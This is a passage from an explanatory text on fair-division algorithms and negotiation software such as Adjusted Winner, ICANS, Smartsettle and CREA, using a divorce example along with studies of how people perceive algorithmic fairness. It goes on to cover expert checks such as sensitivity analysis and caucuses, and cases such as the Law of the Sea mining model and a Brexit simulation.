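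Lying is also risky. Suppose Ana reports the same false points, but Ben has given the house 33 and the pension 42, instead of the 30 and 45 she expected. She loses the house and wins most of a pension she doesn't much want. By her real points she gets about 36, but she would have gotten nearly 60 if she had been honest. If both people lie, the result can be even worse. If Bob lied about the paintings the same way Carol did, each would win the one they liked less and get 25 points instead of 75.

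For these reasons, NYU considers manipulation too difficult to be a practical problem. But on the same website it recommends the procedure for divorce and notes that spouses can often estimate each other's points rather accurately. It answers that this knowledge is usually mutual, which is true of many couples but probably not when only one spouse has ever handled the money.

Aziz and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in the case where both people know each other's points. This is a pair of reports that neither person can improve on alone. With the usual rules for ties there may not be one, but there is always a pair that comes as close to one as we like. In that pair, one person is honest and the other reports almost the same points, which is roughly what Ana did with Ben's. The package can be efficient even when someone lies, as it is after Ana lies to Ben. Their real scores then add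 up to 125, compared with 122.86 without the lie, but Ben gets less.

A different procedure would remove most of the temptation to lie. Brams and Taylor's 1999 patent, *Computer-based method for the fair division of ownership of goods*, also describes Proportional Allocation, which splits every item in the ratio of the two bids. Ana would get 50/80 of the house, 20/65 of the pension, and so on. If both are honest, each scores 53.83. If Ana reports her false points, her real score drops by about three points, to about 50.5, whereas she gained more than twelve by reporting them under Adjusted Winner. But when both are honest, each scores 7.6 points less than under Adjusted Winner, and they have to share everything they own, including the house.

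### What people do when they can misstate

People might be too honest or too confused to try any of this. Dall'Aglio, Di Cagno and colleagues (2021), in *Asserting Fairness Through AI, Mathematics and Experimental Economics*, count Daniel and Parco's 2005 experiment among the first explicit attempts to test a fair-division procedure on people. Daniel and Parco had pairs of players divide two goods with Adjusted Winner and varied what each player knew about the other's preferences.

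When the players wanted the same things and both knew it, their decisions moved towards efficient packages, but only a third of the outcomes were envy-free. Since an honest player never ends up envying the other, someone in each of the remaining pairs must have misstated their values and ended up worse off as a result. When the players were less certain about each other's preferences, they still bid strategically, but twice as many outcomes were envy-free and efficiency rose. When both knew that they wanted different things, they misrepresented their values greatly, but almost every outcome was still efficient and envy-free.

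Misstatement was therefore common, but how much damage it did depended on the conflict. Adjusted Winner still worked well when the players had something to trade. It did worst in the first condition, which is closer to the situation of couples who both want the house and the children.

Other experiments found that people misstate their values. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi found that participants very often manipulated the envy-free procedures being tested, although these still gave fairer results than procedures that promise only a proportional share. Paying people to be honest may not help much. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* quotes earlier researchers who concluded that, in the short term, bonuses could not overcome players' inclination to misrepresent their values, at least not at a reasonable cost.

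### Why inputs stay confidential, and what an expert can detect

Ana's lie worked because she knew Ben's points, so the obvious precaution is to hide them from her. The patent *Computer-based method and apparatus for interactive computer-assisted negotiations* describes a system that hides each party's figures from the other. Each party enters its preferences on its own computer, and a central machine at a neutral site does the joint calculation.

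*Procedural Support for Cooperative Negotiations* (Raith and Su, 2000) explains how secrecy helps in the related problem of dividing rooms and rent among housemates. The program shows one person at a time a set of prices and asks which room they would take. People who don't know what the others have chosen can't tell whether their next choice will be the last, so lying is hard to plan.

The program can detect contradictions. If a housemate turns down a room at $25 and then picks it at $30, although no other room has become more expensive, the program can flag the contradiction or treat it as a change of mind. But Raith and Su admit that it cannot detect strategic choices that are consistent.

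An expert who sees both parties' points has a little more information, and might notice that Ana rated the house and the savings exactly one point higher than Ben did. But nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether she was lying or well informed, because her false report of 31, 43, 16 and 10 is very similar to the 35, 40, 15 and 10 she would have entered honestly if she had understood the pension.

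Questions about whole packages help more. Ana should prefer the pension and the car (53) to the house and the savings (47) according to her false points, but she actually prefers the house and the savings by 70 to 30. If an expert asks her privately which pair she would rather have, she must either contradict her report or repeat the lie. Repeating it may be uncomfortable if she thinks the expert might act on her answer, though a determined liar can still deceive the expert.

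Mistakes about facts are easier to find than lies about preferences, because there is often a document that settles the matter. The expert can ask to see the pension statement, and then ask Ana what she thinks the pension will pay, without knowing how much she really wants it. Checking for factual mistakes is also more valuable than checking for lies, since a party who is honest and well informed is already guaranteed half.

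The expert who holds both sets of points also becomes a risk, because a careless remark such as "he isn't that attached to the house" gives Ana part of what she needs.

### Improving on a deal the parties already have

Smartsettle and One Accord, the program used in the Riverside case, are optimisers. They can start from a tentative agreement and search for a package that both sides prefer. *Computer-based method and apparatus for interactive computer-assisted negotiations* explains the method in detail for a similar system, ICANS.

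In an example of how ICANS works, two parties, Blue and Green, have to settle the price of the electricity Green buys and the minimum flow of water for irrigation. Each makes a proposal, and ICANS looks for a single package that both find as good as their own proposal. If they accept this package, it becomes the tentative agreement, but they can also choose another package as the starting point.

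| Package | Price | Flow | Blue's score | Green's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's proposal | 238 | 143 | 48 | |
| Green's proposal | 157 | 160 | | 74 |
| Tentative agreement | 156 | 140 | 48 | 74 |
| Improved package | 105 | 108 | 71 | 97 |

Judging by the first three rows, Blue cares mostly about keeping the flow down and Green about keeping the price down. Blue is as happy with the tentative agreement as with its own proposal, because the 3-point drop in flow makes up for a price 82 lower. Green accepts a flow 20 lower than it proposed in return for a price just 1 lower. The optimiser therefore reduces both the flow and the price, and each party gains 23 points.

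To find the improved package, ICANS calculates each party's gain G over the tentative agreement and chooses the package that maximises

m + (G₁ + G₂) / M

Here m is the smaller of the two gains and M is a very large number. The first term makes the program raise the gain of whoever gains less. The second term is so small that it matters only when two packages have the same smaller gain, in which case the program picks the one with the larger total. No party may score less than it did under the tentative agreement, and the parties can repeat the search until it finds nothing better.

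Adjusted Winner also maximises the lower of two figures, as Aziz and colleagues prove, but those figures are the parties' total scores. ICANS uses their gains over the tentative agreement, so it does not correct a poor result in that agreement. Blue was 26 points below Green before the improvement and still is afterwards. This is not necessarily unfair, because the two parties' points are not comparable.

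A wrong weight can lead the software to recommend a deal that leaves one party worse off. Suppose Riverside and the department have tentatively agreed on no scrubber and no subsidy. Riverside has told the software that avoiding a Technoclean is worth $300,000, and the department has told it that getting one installed is worth $400,000. The optimiser proposes a Technoclean with a subsidy of $350,000, which gives each side an apparent gain of $50,000. If the engineers underestimated the running costs and the Technoclean really costs Riverside $400,000, the mill loses $50,000 by accepting, even though its screen shows a $50,000 gain. With the correct figure, the trade would have offered no overall gain.

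Riverside at least has an earlier package, the tentative agreement, to compare with the new one. Its managers have already decided that the agreement is acceptable, so an expert can ask them what they would give up by leaving it. Ana and Ben have no such comparison, because even their first package comes from Adjusted Winner.

When a party leaves its preferences incomplete, ICANS fills the gaps with default values. By default, satisfaction rises in a straight line across each issue's range, and moving any issue from its worst outcome to its best is worth the same as moving any other. The fewer packages a party compares, the more its weights depend on these defaults. The patent favours even swaps between packages, and calls a decision maker who cannot make them "not a qualified negotiator". The program will still calculate an optimal package for such a person, using weights they never chose.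 The expert should therefore find out which figures a party entered and which the software filled in.

Each party can also enter its fallback into ICANS in confidence, and the program searches for a package at least as good for each party as its fallback. If it finds none, it concludes that an agreement is probably impossible, provided that the preferences are complete and accurate. A party that exaggerates its fallback could therefore end a negotiation that had room for a deal.

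The original Adjusted Winner procedure does not consider what each party would get without an agreement. If a court would give Ana the house and all the savings, worth 70 points to her, she has good reason to refuse a package worth 61.43, even if it is envy-free. Raith and Welzel (1998), in *Adjusted Winner*, extend the procedure to account for such outside options.

### What each kind of output guarantees

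A mathematical proof, a record of accurate predictions and a well-written paragraph support a recommendation in very different ways, but they can look equally authoritative on a screen.

| Output | What it guarantees | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Division algorithm (Adjusted Winner) | Equal scores, an efficient package and at least half the points for each of two parties | The points match what each party would want if it understood the items |
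| Optimiser | An efficient package in which no party scores below the tentative agreement | The ranges, weights and constraints are right |
| Court predictor | At most a known rate of accuracy over many cases | The facts are right and the case resembles the past ones |
| Language model | Nothing formal | None that would create a guarantee |

Proving that an algorithm has certain properties doesn't settle which properties are worth having. Dall'Aglio and colleagues, who worked on an EU project to design division software for family and company law, compared two leading criteria. The egalitarian solution gives the parties equal satisfaction at the highest possible level. The Nash solution maximises the product of their scores, which guarantees an efficient and envy-free package but usually not an equal one. With the points in the first table, the egalitarian solution gives Ana and Ben 61.43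 points each. The Nash solution gives Ana the house and all the savings, for 70 points, and Ben the pension and the car, for 55. No item has to be split, and both still get more than half their points. Dall'Aglio and colleagues conclude that neither criterion is better in every case. Whoever chose the algorithm therefore made a choice, before Ana entered anything, that changes her score by 8.57 points.

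The guarantees also weaken with three or more parties, because no procedure can then always deliver equal scores, efficiency and freedom from envy together. In an NYU example, the only efficient division with equal scores gives Ann, Bob and Carol 40 points each, but Ann values Bob's item at 50, so she envies him.

A court predictor such as Split-Up does not depend on what the parties want, so Ana's failure to appreciate the pension would not by itself affect the result. Factual errors would affect it, and in the hypothetical Split-Up case, an error about custody alone could move the husband's predicted share by 18 percentage points. A predictor's accuracy is also an average, so even if it comes close to the court's decision in nine cases out of ten, Ana and Ben cannot tell whether theirs is one of the exceptions. An unusual pension or a recent change in the law makes a poor prediction more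 likely.

A language model might divide Ana and Ben's property correctly and explain the result better than any of these programs. But the way it produces text doesn't ensure that the scores are equal or the package efficient, and it may give a different answer if Ana describes the same facts differently. Developers can avoid part of this problem by using the model only to question the parties and convert their answers to points, which it then passes to an algorithm. The proof then covers the division, but not the conversion of Ana's words to points. If she says that the pension isn't worth much, the model may enter 20. It may also ask her what she thinks the pension will pay, which Adjusted Winner cannot do, but nobody can prove that it will.

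## Checking and explaining the recommendation

Ana and Ben's first package gave each of them 61.43 points, and the arithmetic was correct. An expert who only repeated the calculation would have approved the package and missed Ana's misunderstanding of the pension. More useful checks compare the package with information the program doesn't have, such as documents, the law, the cost of a court case and the parties' plans for next month.

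### Facts, law and the fallback

The expert can start by comparing the entries with the deeds, the bank balances and the pension statement. If a figure is wrong, the expert has to correct it and run the program again, even if the package looks reasonable, because one figure can change who gets several items.

The package also has to be lawful. Legal researchers described 36 actual cases of inheritance, divorce and company liquidation for CREA, the EU project in which Dall'Aglio and colleagues designed their division software. The law may require one person to receive an item whole, or prevent the same person from receiving two particular items. The parties may have unequal entitlements, or debts to divide as well as property. The expert enters such a rule as a constraint and asks for a new package, which may lack the properties that made the software attractive. For instance, if nobody may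 split the house, one spouse may envy the other's share. CREA's designers therefore want the software to check which properties still hold and report how far the package falls short of the others. They recommend leaving child custody out of the calculation.

The expert also privately compares the package with each party's fallback. Suppose a court would award Ana 70 points. The package's 61.43 points are still better for her if the case would cost her more than about 12 per cent of what she wins. The court's decision is also uncertain. If her lawyer thinks there is an even chance that she would get only the house, worth 50 points, her expected result falls to 60 before costs. If the package is still worse than her fallback, the expert can search again with both parties' fallbacks as minimums, as ICANS does, and tell the parties if no package meets both.

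### Changing the uncertain weights

In a sensitivity analysis, the expert changes an input within its plausible range and checks whether the recommendation changes. Suppose Ana is unsure how many points to give the pension. The expert keeps Ben's points the same and raises Ana's points for the pension, taking them from her points for the house and the savings.

| Ana's points (house, pension, savings, car) | Ana receives | Ben receives | Score for each |
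|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 20, 10 | House, 57% of savings | Pension, car, 43% of savings | 61.4 |
| 43, 30, 17, 10 | House, 84% of savings | Pension, car, 16% of savings | 57.3 |
| 39, 35, 16, 10 | House, all savings | Pension, car | 55.0 |
| 35, 40, 15, 10 | House, car, half of savings | Pension, half of savings | 52.5 |
| 31, 46, 13, 10 | House, 43% of pension | 57% of pension, savings, car | 50.7 |

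In the first four rows, Ana gets the house and Ben gets the pension, so the expert doesn't need her exact figure to settle who gets them. The division of the savings and the car does change, and this accounts for all of the nearly nine points Ana lost through her mistake. Once her figure for the pension reaches somewhere between 40 and 46, the program starts to split the pension too. So the expert next asks whether the pension could be worth almost half of everything to Ana. If she can't rule that out, they need to go back to the elicitation, and perhaps pay for a valuation.

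The expert should test Ben's points in the same way and then change the doubtful weights all at once, because two errors that are harmless separately can together alter the package.

Some algorithms react less to small errors than others. Dall'Aglio and colleagues compared their two criteria in a simple case with two people and two divisible goods, where one person knows the other's preferences. Small changes in that person's bids did not affect the Nash solution. Similarly, the Nash solution gives Ana the house and all the savings in each of the first three rows. With it, she would have lost 2.5 points from her mistake about the pension instead of 8.93.

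### Missing issues and packages that won't work

The software rates a package as efficient by comparing it only with other packages that the form can express. Ana and Ben's form has four items and no dates. Suppose Ben needs three months to find somewhere to live, and Ana is happy to stay with her sister until then. Letting Ben remain in the house for those months would help him without making Ana worse off, but the program cannot propose it.

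To find missing issues, the expert can ask Ana and Ben each to describe the first few months after signing, including who pays the mortgage in March. They can settle the three months of payments in a separate clause, since neither objects. A missing issue that they disagree about takes more work, because weights are relative and both of them have to distribute their 100 points again.

The same conversation may show that one party cannot carry out the package. Brams and Taylor, in a chapter reprinted in *Algorithmic Conflict Resolution* (Romeo, Dall'Aglio and Giacalone, 2019), consider a spouse who wins the house but cannot afford to maintain it. The house alone is worth little to that spouse. Brams and Taylor suggest redefining the issue so that one spouse would win the house with a maintenance allowance and the other would win it without one.

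Split items also cause problems. In one of CREA's examples, three brothers inherit six flats in Zadar and Zagreb. One is a mechanic with a workshop in one of the flats, and another is a travel agent. CREA has two procedures. In the first, the brothers bid on the flats, and the travel agent gets 32 per cent of one flat while the third brother gets the other 68 per cent. The smaller share is worth €38,400 at the market price, and the example lists no cash to buy it with. The second procedure uses star ratings and divides the same flat three ways, leaving the mechanic with 2 per cent, or about €2,400. He might still have to sign whenever his brothers want to sell or rebuild.

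In a divorce example from the same book, the program splits a seaside flat 84 to 16. The couple also has €1.5 million in cash to split equally, so the wife can buy the husband's share for €200,000. For the brothers, the expert would have to mark the flat as indivisible and run the program again, or help them agree on a loan.

### What a score does not mean

The star procedure gives the brothers equal satisfaction scores but shares with different market values. The mechanic's share is worth €204,614, the third brother's €209,197 and the travel agent's €218,189. Dall'Aglio and colleagues prove that whoever gets a share worth less always gets goods that he rated more highly on average, and they want the software to tell the parties this.

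Whether this makes up for the difference depends on how much a star is worth. In CREA's formula, three stars leave an item at its market price, and each star above or below three typically raises or lowers its value by 10 per cent. The mechanic gives the workshop flat five stars because he needs it to earn his living, so its €77,000 counts as about €93,000. Losing the workshop might cost him far more than the extra €16,000, but five stars is the most he can give. The designers chose the 10 per cent, and they suggest that judges and lawyers could help set a better figure.

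Scores also do not measure need. Ana and Ben each have 100 points, whatever they earn and however much they care about the outcome. Their identical scores of 61.43 mean that each gets about 61 per cent of what they would have if they got everything, measured by their own points. The scores would still match if Ben had a good salary and Ana had none and could not pay the heating bill.

### When people reject a fair division

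The parties may consider a package unfair even if it passes all these checks. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) studied this using Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores, goods and credit for group work. Its algorithms have mathematical guarantees like those of Adjusted Winner.

In Lee and Baykal's first study, 55 people took part in 20 sessions at Carnegie Mellon University, in groups of two to five. Some groups divided imaginary rents or chores. Others divided real snacks, or divided the credit for a guessing game to set their shares of a $10 reward. About half of the participants discussed their preferences before entering them. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of their own result at 5.04 on average and the group's result at 4.95. But 30 per cent rated their own result at 4 or lower, and 36 per cent rated the group's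 result that low. Lee and Baykal call these ratings "less than fair", which is a little harsh for a 4, the midpoint of the scale.

The interviews help explain the low ratings. About two thirds of the participants thought an even distribution was essential to fairness, and one was pleased to receive more than the others but still called the division unfair. Spliddit works from each person's own valuations and does not try to give everyone the same amount. Some participants wanted to give way to a person with less money or a stronger preference, but the website had no place to enter that. Others struggled to turn their preferences into numbers. The chores page compared every task with one picked at random, so a strong dislike of that task could distort all the answers. Some participants deliberately misstated their preferences, either to get what they wanted or to help someone else.

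Not everyone preferred to talk. Nine people thought Spliddit was fairer because it was objective, and 14 valued it as a go-between in otherwise uncomfortable situations.

The second study compared Spliddit with discussion. Lee and Baykal had 103 people divide and then do the chores needed to prepare a kitchen for a party, such as mopping the floor, washing eleven dishes and sorting rubbish. Fifty people in 16 groups entered their preferences in Spliddit without consulting each other. The other 53, in 17 groups, had ten minutes to agree on a division.

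| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | Spliddit | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Own chores | 4.76 | 6 |
| The group's division | 4 | 6 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the ratings did not change after people did the chores. The exact size of the second difference is less certain because the paper gives a standard error of 4.31 beside the 4, which cannot be right on a seven-point scale.

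Lee and Baykal predicted that people with more interpersonal power, who tend to lead discussions and influence groups, would favour discussion. These people did rate the group's division as noticeably fairer after a discussion, while people with little such power rated the two methods about the same. The effect was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear in people's ratings of their own chores. The researchers also expected programmers to prefer the algorithm, but programmers found their own algorithmic results less fair. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Lee and Baykal suggest that programmers may have expected more control over the result, or known more about the limits of such systems.

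People in the discussion groups often judged a division by how the group had reached it. Some considered their share fair because they had volunteered for it, even when it turned out to be more work. Fourteen people assumed that the others were content because they had agreed to their tasks, and 14 had given way for the good of the group. Many groups also assigned chores by skill. For example, one person who had spent years juicing lemons in kitchens took the lemonade task. But another participant described taking the lead early and getting first pick of the tasks, so a discussion that feels fair can still favour whoever dominates it.

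The participants were mostly strangers dividing small chores, and a divorcing couple may find ten minutes of discussion much less pleasant. Neither condition included an expert, and Lee and Baykal say researchers should test facilitators.

### What raised the ratings later

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tried to improve Spliddit by explaining it. Seventy-one people in 23 groups divided snacks, which they kept. Each group first saw only the result. The researchers then explained the algorithm's standards of fairness and showed a table of everyone's preferences and allocations. Finally, the participants could change the allocation, first individually and then together.

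Explaining the standards did not make the result seem fairer. Showing people the table had mixed effects, because some discovered that their share was better than they had thought and others that it was worse. Letting people change the allocation improved all the ratings. However, every group went through the steps in the same order, and the last step included a discussion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being able to change the result from the effect of discussing it. The researchers also surveyed people only once after both explanations, so their separate conclusions about each explanation depend largely on interviews.

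Other research also suggests that explanation has limited effects. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) tested, in a laboratory study and two online studies, whether the style of explanation affected how just people found algorithmic decisions. In Lee and colleagues' summary, style had no effect on perceived fairness. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) found that explanations made people feel better informed and that the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but it found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. A lawyer who checks a system's output out of the parties' sight may catch errors, but the parties may not regard the process as any fairer unless they can challenge the result.

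### The CREA experiment

CREA's researchers tested whether people would accept divisions proposed by a computer. In the experiment, which Romeo and colleagues include in their book, 68 students at LUISS University in Rome worked in anonymous pairs and divided sets of goods over ten rounds. The computer assigned each student bids and star ratings for the goods and displayed one division based on the Nash solution and one based on the egalitarian solution. Each student said which division they preferred. The computer then picked one of the two divisions at random, and each student accepted or rejected it.

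The students showed no overall preference, choosing the Nash division 348 times out of 680 and the egalitarian one 332 times. Women leaned towards Nash and men towards the egalitarian solution, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The students accepted the proposed division 94.7 per cent of the time, even though it was often not their preferred one. The researchers call this encouraging for the use of algorithms in legal disputes.

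The acceptance rate is weak evidence of fairness because refusing was so expensive. If either student refused, the pair went to an imaginary court, which gave each of them half the market value of the goods and then deducted 30 per cent of that for costs, leaving each with 35 per cent of the total. For the six goods in the book's example, worth 632 units, each student would have received 221 units, compared with 316 for an even split without costs. A student who cared only about money should therefore have accepted any division worth more than 221 units, though Dall'Aglio and colleagues later described the deduction as slight.

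Students also earned the market value of what they received, regardless of the bids and stars the computer had assigned to them. A student with five stars for a good earned nothing extra by getting it, so had little reason to care about the satisfaction that the algorithms were designed to equalise. The researchers acknowledge that students may have trusted the computer or may simply have wanted to avoid the costs, but they could not tell which, because no group received the same proposals from a human.

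Real couples face the same pressure. If Ana accepts a package because she cannot afford a lawyer, her signature is poor evidence that the package is good.

### What to tell a party

An expert explaining the first package to Ana could begin with what she would own and what she would have to live on, and leave the score until later. She would keep the house and four sevenths of the savings but have no pension from the marriage, mainly because she gave the pension only 20 points. The expert can show her what the pension would pay each month and ask whether 20 still seems right. She also needs to know how the package compares with going to court, what the expert could not check, and how she can object.

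Concrete terms matter because people may approve of a principle but dislike its results. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people preferred different principles depending on whether they considered them in the abstract or in concrete examples. Ana, for example, may agree that equal satisfaction is fair but still object to a result that leaves her without a pension in old age.

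The expert cannot explain everything, because some explanations would reveal one party's preferences to the other. If Ana learns the exact figure at which the program would start to split the pension, she can infer roughly how many points Ben gave it and use that if they run the program again. Lee and colleagues could show everyone's preferences in a table because no one minded the others knowing how much they liked chocolate.

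CREA's bidding procedure offers a partial solution. It calculates a price for each flat and gives each brother an imaginary budget of €210,000, a third of the total value. The third brother can check that his best bargain is the flat priced at €133,000, for which he bid €156,000. After buying it he has €77,000 left, which buys 68 per cent of another flat priced at €113,000. This is what the program awarded him. He can follow the calculation without seeing his brothers' bids. But the check only confirms that his share follows from his bids and the prices, so it would not reveal that he had misjudged a flat when he bid.

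### Better judgement or easier acceptance

Most of these studies measured how fair people thought a result was, which depends partly on whether they liked it. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people who learned that an algorithm had failed them rated the process about one point lower on a seven-point scale. Telling people that the algorithm was biased against particular groups lowered the rating by only about 0.4 points. Ana might therefore be satisfied with a package with a serious error in her favour.

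Giving people control over the result raises a similar problem. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) raises the question of how perceived fairness relates to the IKEA effect, the tendency to value something more because one helped to make it. The groups that rearranged their snacks may have found a better division, and Lee and colleagues say that people adjusted the result to fit their circumstances. But they might also have preferred a worse division because they had helped to make it.

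Researchers could test this directly by giving people a package that contains a mistake like Ana's, explaining the package to half of them, and counting how many in each half notice the mistake. None of these experiments did that. Until one does, the expert has better reason to trust an explanation that leads a party to correct an input than one the party merely accepts.

The wording of a question can also affect whether people approve of a recommendation. Hosseini and colleagues gave 150 online participants imaginary shares of pirate treasure. More of them approved of their share when asked whether it was acceptable than when asked whether they would swap it for someone else's. They also found their shares fairer when they could see what everyone received but not how much the others valued it, although this effect was clear only for the question about acceptability. Asking Ana whether her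 share is acceptable is therefore more likely to get her signature. An expert who wants to find mistakes would show her the pension statement and ask whether she would prefer Ben's share, which she would.

An explanation becomes advocacy when the expert chooses what to say by how it affects the chance of a settlement. Dall'Aglio and colleagues come close to this when they advise keeping the brothers' bids private. Measured by each brother's own bids, the mechanic's share is worth €225,000 and the travel agent's €250,300, and the researchers worry that comparing the two might lead someone to complain. Preventing complaints is a poor reason to withhold information, since a complaint may be the first sign of a wrong input. A better reason for secrecy is that it makes lying harder. An expert prone to automation bias, the habit of following software without the usual checking, may not notice that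 the explanation has become advocacy.

One precaution is to give each party the best argument against the package as well as the arguments for it. The expert might tell Ana that the Nash solution, an equally respectable criterion, would give her more. But the expert also works for Ben, who would get less. The expert should therefore explain both criteria and have the couple choose one before they enter any points, because once they see the scores, each has a reason to call whichever criterion gives them more the fairer one.

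## Working between the software and the parties

Ana and Ben have chosen equal scores as their criterion and entered their points. The expert has a package on the screen that neither of them has seen. What happens to the package depends on whether the couple trust the procedure, what each has told the expert in private, and who sees it first.

### One package, from consent to signature

Before the couple enter any points, the expert needs their consent. Ana and Ben should know who made the program, who pays for it and who keeps their figures, and that either of them can refuse the package without giving a reason. They should also agree at the start that each may revise their points until both have confirmed them. Otherwise, a later change will look like a favour to whoever asked for it.

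The expert then meets each party alone, which mediators call a caucus. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 13 of whom use caucuses. One said people can admit things in a caucus that they would not admit in front of someone they distrust. Another uses the privacy to ask, "Could you actually pay this?"

Suppose Ben says in his caucus that he would take less than his share to stay out of court, and Ana says in hers that she will sign almost anything to be out of the house by summer. Either remark would be valuable to the other spouse, so the expert cannot pass it on without permission. Not acting on the remarks is harder, because an expert who wants to finish the case quickly now knows that Ana is the one to press.

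Disputes that depend on scientific questions may need a more formal version of the caucus. *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention* (Nyhart and Dauer, 1986) describes a neutral science adviser who consults each side's scientists in confidence. The adviser then reports what the scientists know, what they dispute and what nobody can find out at a reasonable cost. The negotiators start from that report.

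It is safer for the expert to go through the doubtful inputs with each spouse alone, and to show the package only when both have confirmed their points. The package on the screen still contains Ana's mistake about the pension. If the expert shows it to both of them and Ana then corrects her points, the next package will no longer give Ben the car, and his score will drop by nearly nine points, although he changed nothing. No agreement ever gave him the car, but he will have seen it on his side of the screen and will probably feel that he has lost it. If Ana needs to see a draft before she can tell what her points mean, Ben should get one too, although he may then become attached to the car.

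Smartsettle protects a party who accepts a proposal the other refuses. Thiessen and Holt (2017), in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*, explain that everyone sees the proposals but each party accepts in secret, and the system announces a deal only when the acceptances overlap. If Ben accepts and Ana doesn't, she never learns that he would have settled for those terms. The drawback is that parties refuse without giving a reason, so the expert has to ask for one.

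Ana refuses the corrected package because she won't give Ben half of "my mother's money". If part of the savings came from an inheritance, the law may exclude that part from the division. The expert then has to take it off the list and ask both spouses to distribute their points again, because changing a weight would not help. Ben will want to know why there is a third package, so the expert needs Ana's permission to mention the inheritance before running the program again.

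Ben, who has always handled the money, may answer that the computer gave them equal scores and there is nothing left to discuss. Ana is tempted to sign. The expert can point out that equal scores don't oblige her to accept, give her a week, and send her to her own lawyer. This also makes the settlement more likely to last. One of the mediators interviewed had a case reopen a year later because a spouse had not been able to review the agreement with a lawyer and would not sign it.

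Recognising the weaker party is difficult too. The same mediator thought a short session had gone well until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive. Formal screening may also miss such cases. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite screening tools that detect as few as 30 per cent of partner violence cases.

### The mining model at the Law of the Sea conference

Ana can look up what the pension pays, but the diplomats who negotiated over deep-seabed mining in the 1970s had no such figures, because nobody had yet mined the ocean floor commercially. About 150 nations took part in the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, whose tasks included settling the finances of deep-ocean mining and of a new international mining body. How much a company could afford to pay depended on costs that no one had observed, and each side had reasons to doubt the other's estimates.

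In the late 1970s, J. D. Nyhart led the development of a computer simulation of the technology and economics of such a mine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nyhart and Dauer call it an "ordained model", one that the parties accept from outside instead of building themselves. Many of the interests at the conference used it, so a delegation could test its own proposal as well as an opponent's. Being able to run these tests is a better reason to trust a model than the reputation of the university that built it.

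Such a model can help find terms that both sides prefer, as an invented example shows. One side wants a company to pay $50 million on signing the contract, six years before the mine earns anything. If the company discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, it would be just as willing to pay 50 × 1.15⁶, or about $116 million, in year six. If the recipient discounts at 5 per cent, it would accept 50 × 1.05⁶, or about $67 million, in year six. Both sides would prefer any year-six payment between those two figures to $50 million on signing.

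*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations that used analytic models. It describes how adversaries can be "convinced" to leave entrenched positions without "conceding" to their opponents when a model appears independent and credible. The delegation that asked for $50 million, for example, can drop the demand because of a calculation, without giving in to anyone. The expert who brings Ana's objections to Ben does something similar on a smaller scale, since Ben may find it easier to accept a corrected entry than a demand from Ana.

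It is harder to establish how much the MIT model changed. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) write in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* that it "helped to bring consensus", but Nyhart is judging his own project. The talks did produce a sophisticated agreement on the finances of mining, which Sebenius (1984) discusses in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*. It is impossible to know whether the delegations would have reached it without the model, because there was no second conference to compare.

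The agreement also failed to win over the United States. On 2 March 1981, as delegations gathered in New York for what many hoped would be the final session, the Reagan administration announced that it was not prepared to conclude the convention there. Richardson, in *Law in the Making*, describes the consternation this caused at the United Nations. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) blame the delay in reaching consensus on the 1982 convention mainly on objections from the United States and other industrial nations to its mining provisions. They also note that the economic prospects of seabed mining seemed to be crumbling at the time. Sebenius had warned that the rationality of models may prove irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash, and the American refusal looks like such a case. A better estimate of costs could help negotiators set a payment, but it could not resolve a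 government's objections to the terms on which mining was to take place.

Nyhart and Dauer see another weakness in a model built by outsiders, which is that parties who took no part in building it may not feel bound by the result. Building a model together makes the negotiators more committed, but the people they represent may feel left out and be less willing to accept the outcome. Experts who work with delegations therefore have to consider who will explain the model to those people.

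MIT researchers still advise on seabed mining. In March 2023 Richard Roth presented an updated financial model to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates such mining, according to IISD/ENB (2023), which reports on environmental negotiations. Workshop slides from MIT (2022) show how comments go back into such a model. The organisers had planned to compare the costs of the main metal-processing routes, but the participants instead discussed the many choices of process and how to treat them in the model. They reached some consensus on one process and suggested a variant. Like Ana's complaint about her mother's money, the discussion changed what the modellers had to calculate.

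### Brexit in an hour

Engineers can estimate the costs in the mining model from outside, but what governments want is harder to estimate that way. In *BREXIT 2.0 Negotiation Simulation with Smartsettle Infinity*, Holt, Ross and colleagues set out to resolve Brexit in a one-hour session at a 2018 conference in Liverpool (the journal issue is dated 2017). One team member acted as facilitator, and the other three represented the United Kingdom, the European Parliament and the EU's member states. They deduced each party's preferences from public information on the internet.

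Their form had ten entries, including a separation payment of £20 billion to £70 billion spread over one to ten years. Each party entered a private discount rate, so the software could look for gains from timing like those in the mining example. A shared constraint ruled out packages that both kept Britain in the customs union and imposed border controls in Ireland. The member states gave their largest weight, 112 points, to revenue from tariffs on industrial goods and their second largest, 50 points, to the separation payment.

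The audience saw only the last phase, from the member states' side, while robots played the other two parties. Secret acceptances produced a first agreement worth 196 points to the member states, and the optimiser then found one worth 212, which was also better for the others. Holt and colleagues call this a 17 per cent increase, measured from a package the member states would have found unacceptable. Measured from zero, it is about 8 per cent. A point was worth £1 billion of separation payment, so the 16 extra points would appear to be worth £16 billion, but no government had confirmed the assumption that tariff revenue mattered more than twice as much to it as the payment.

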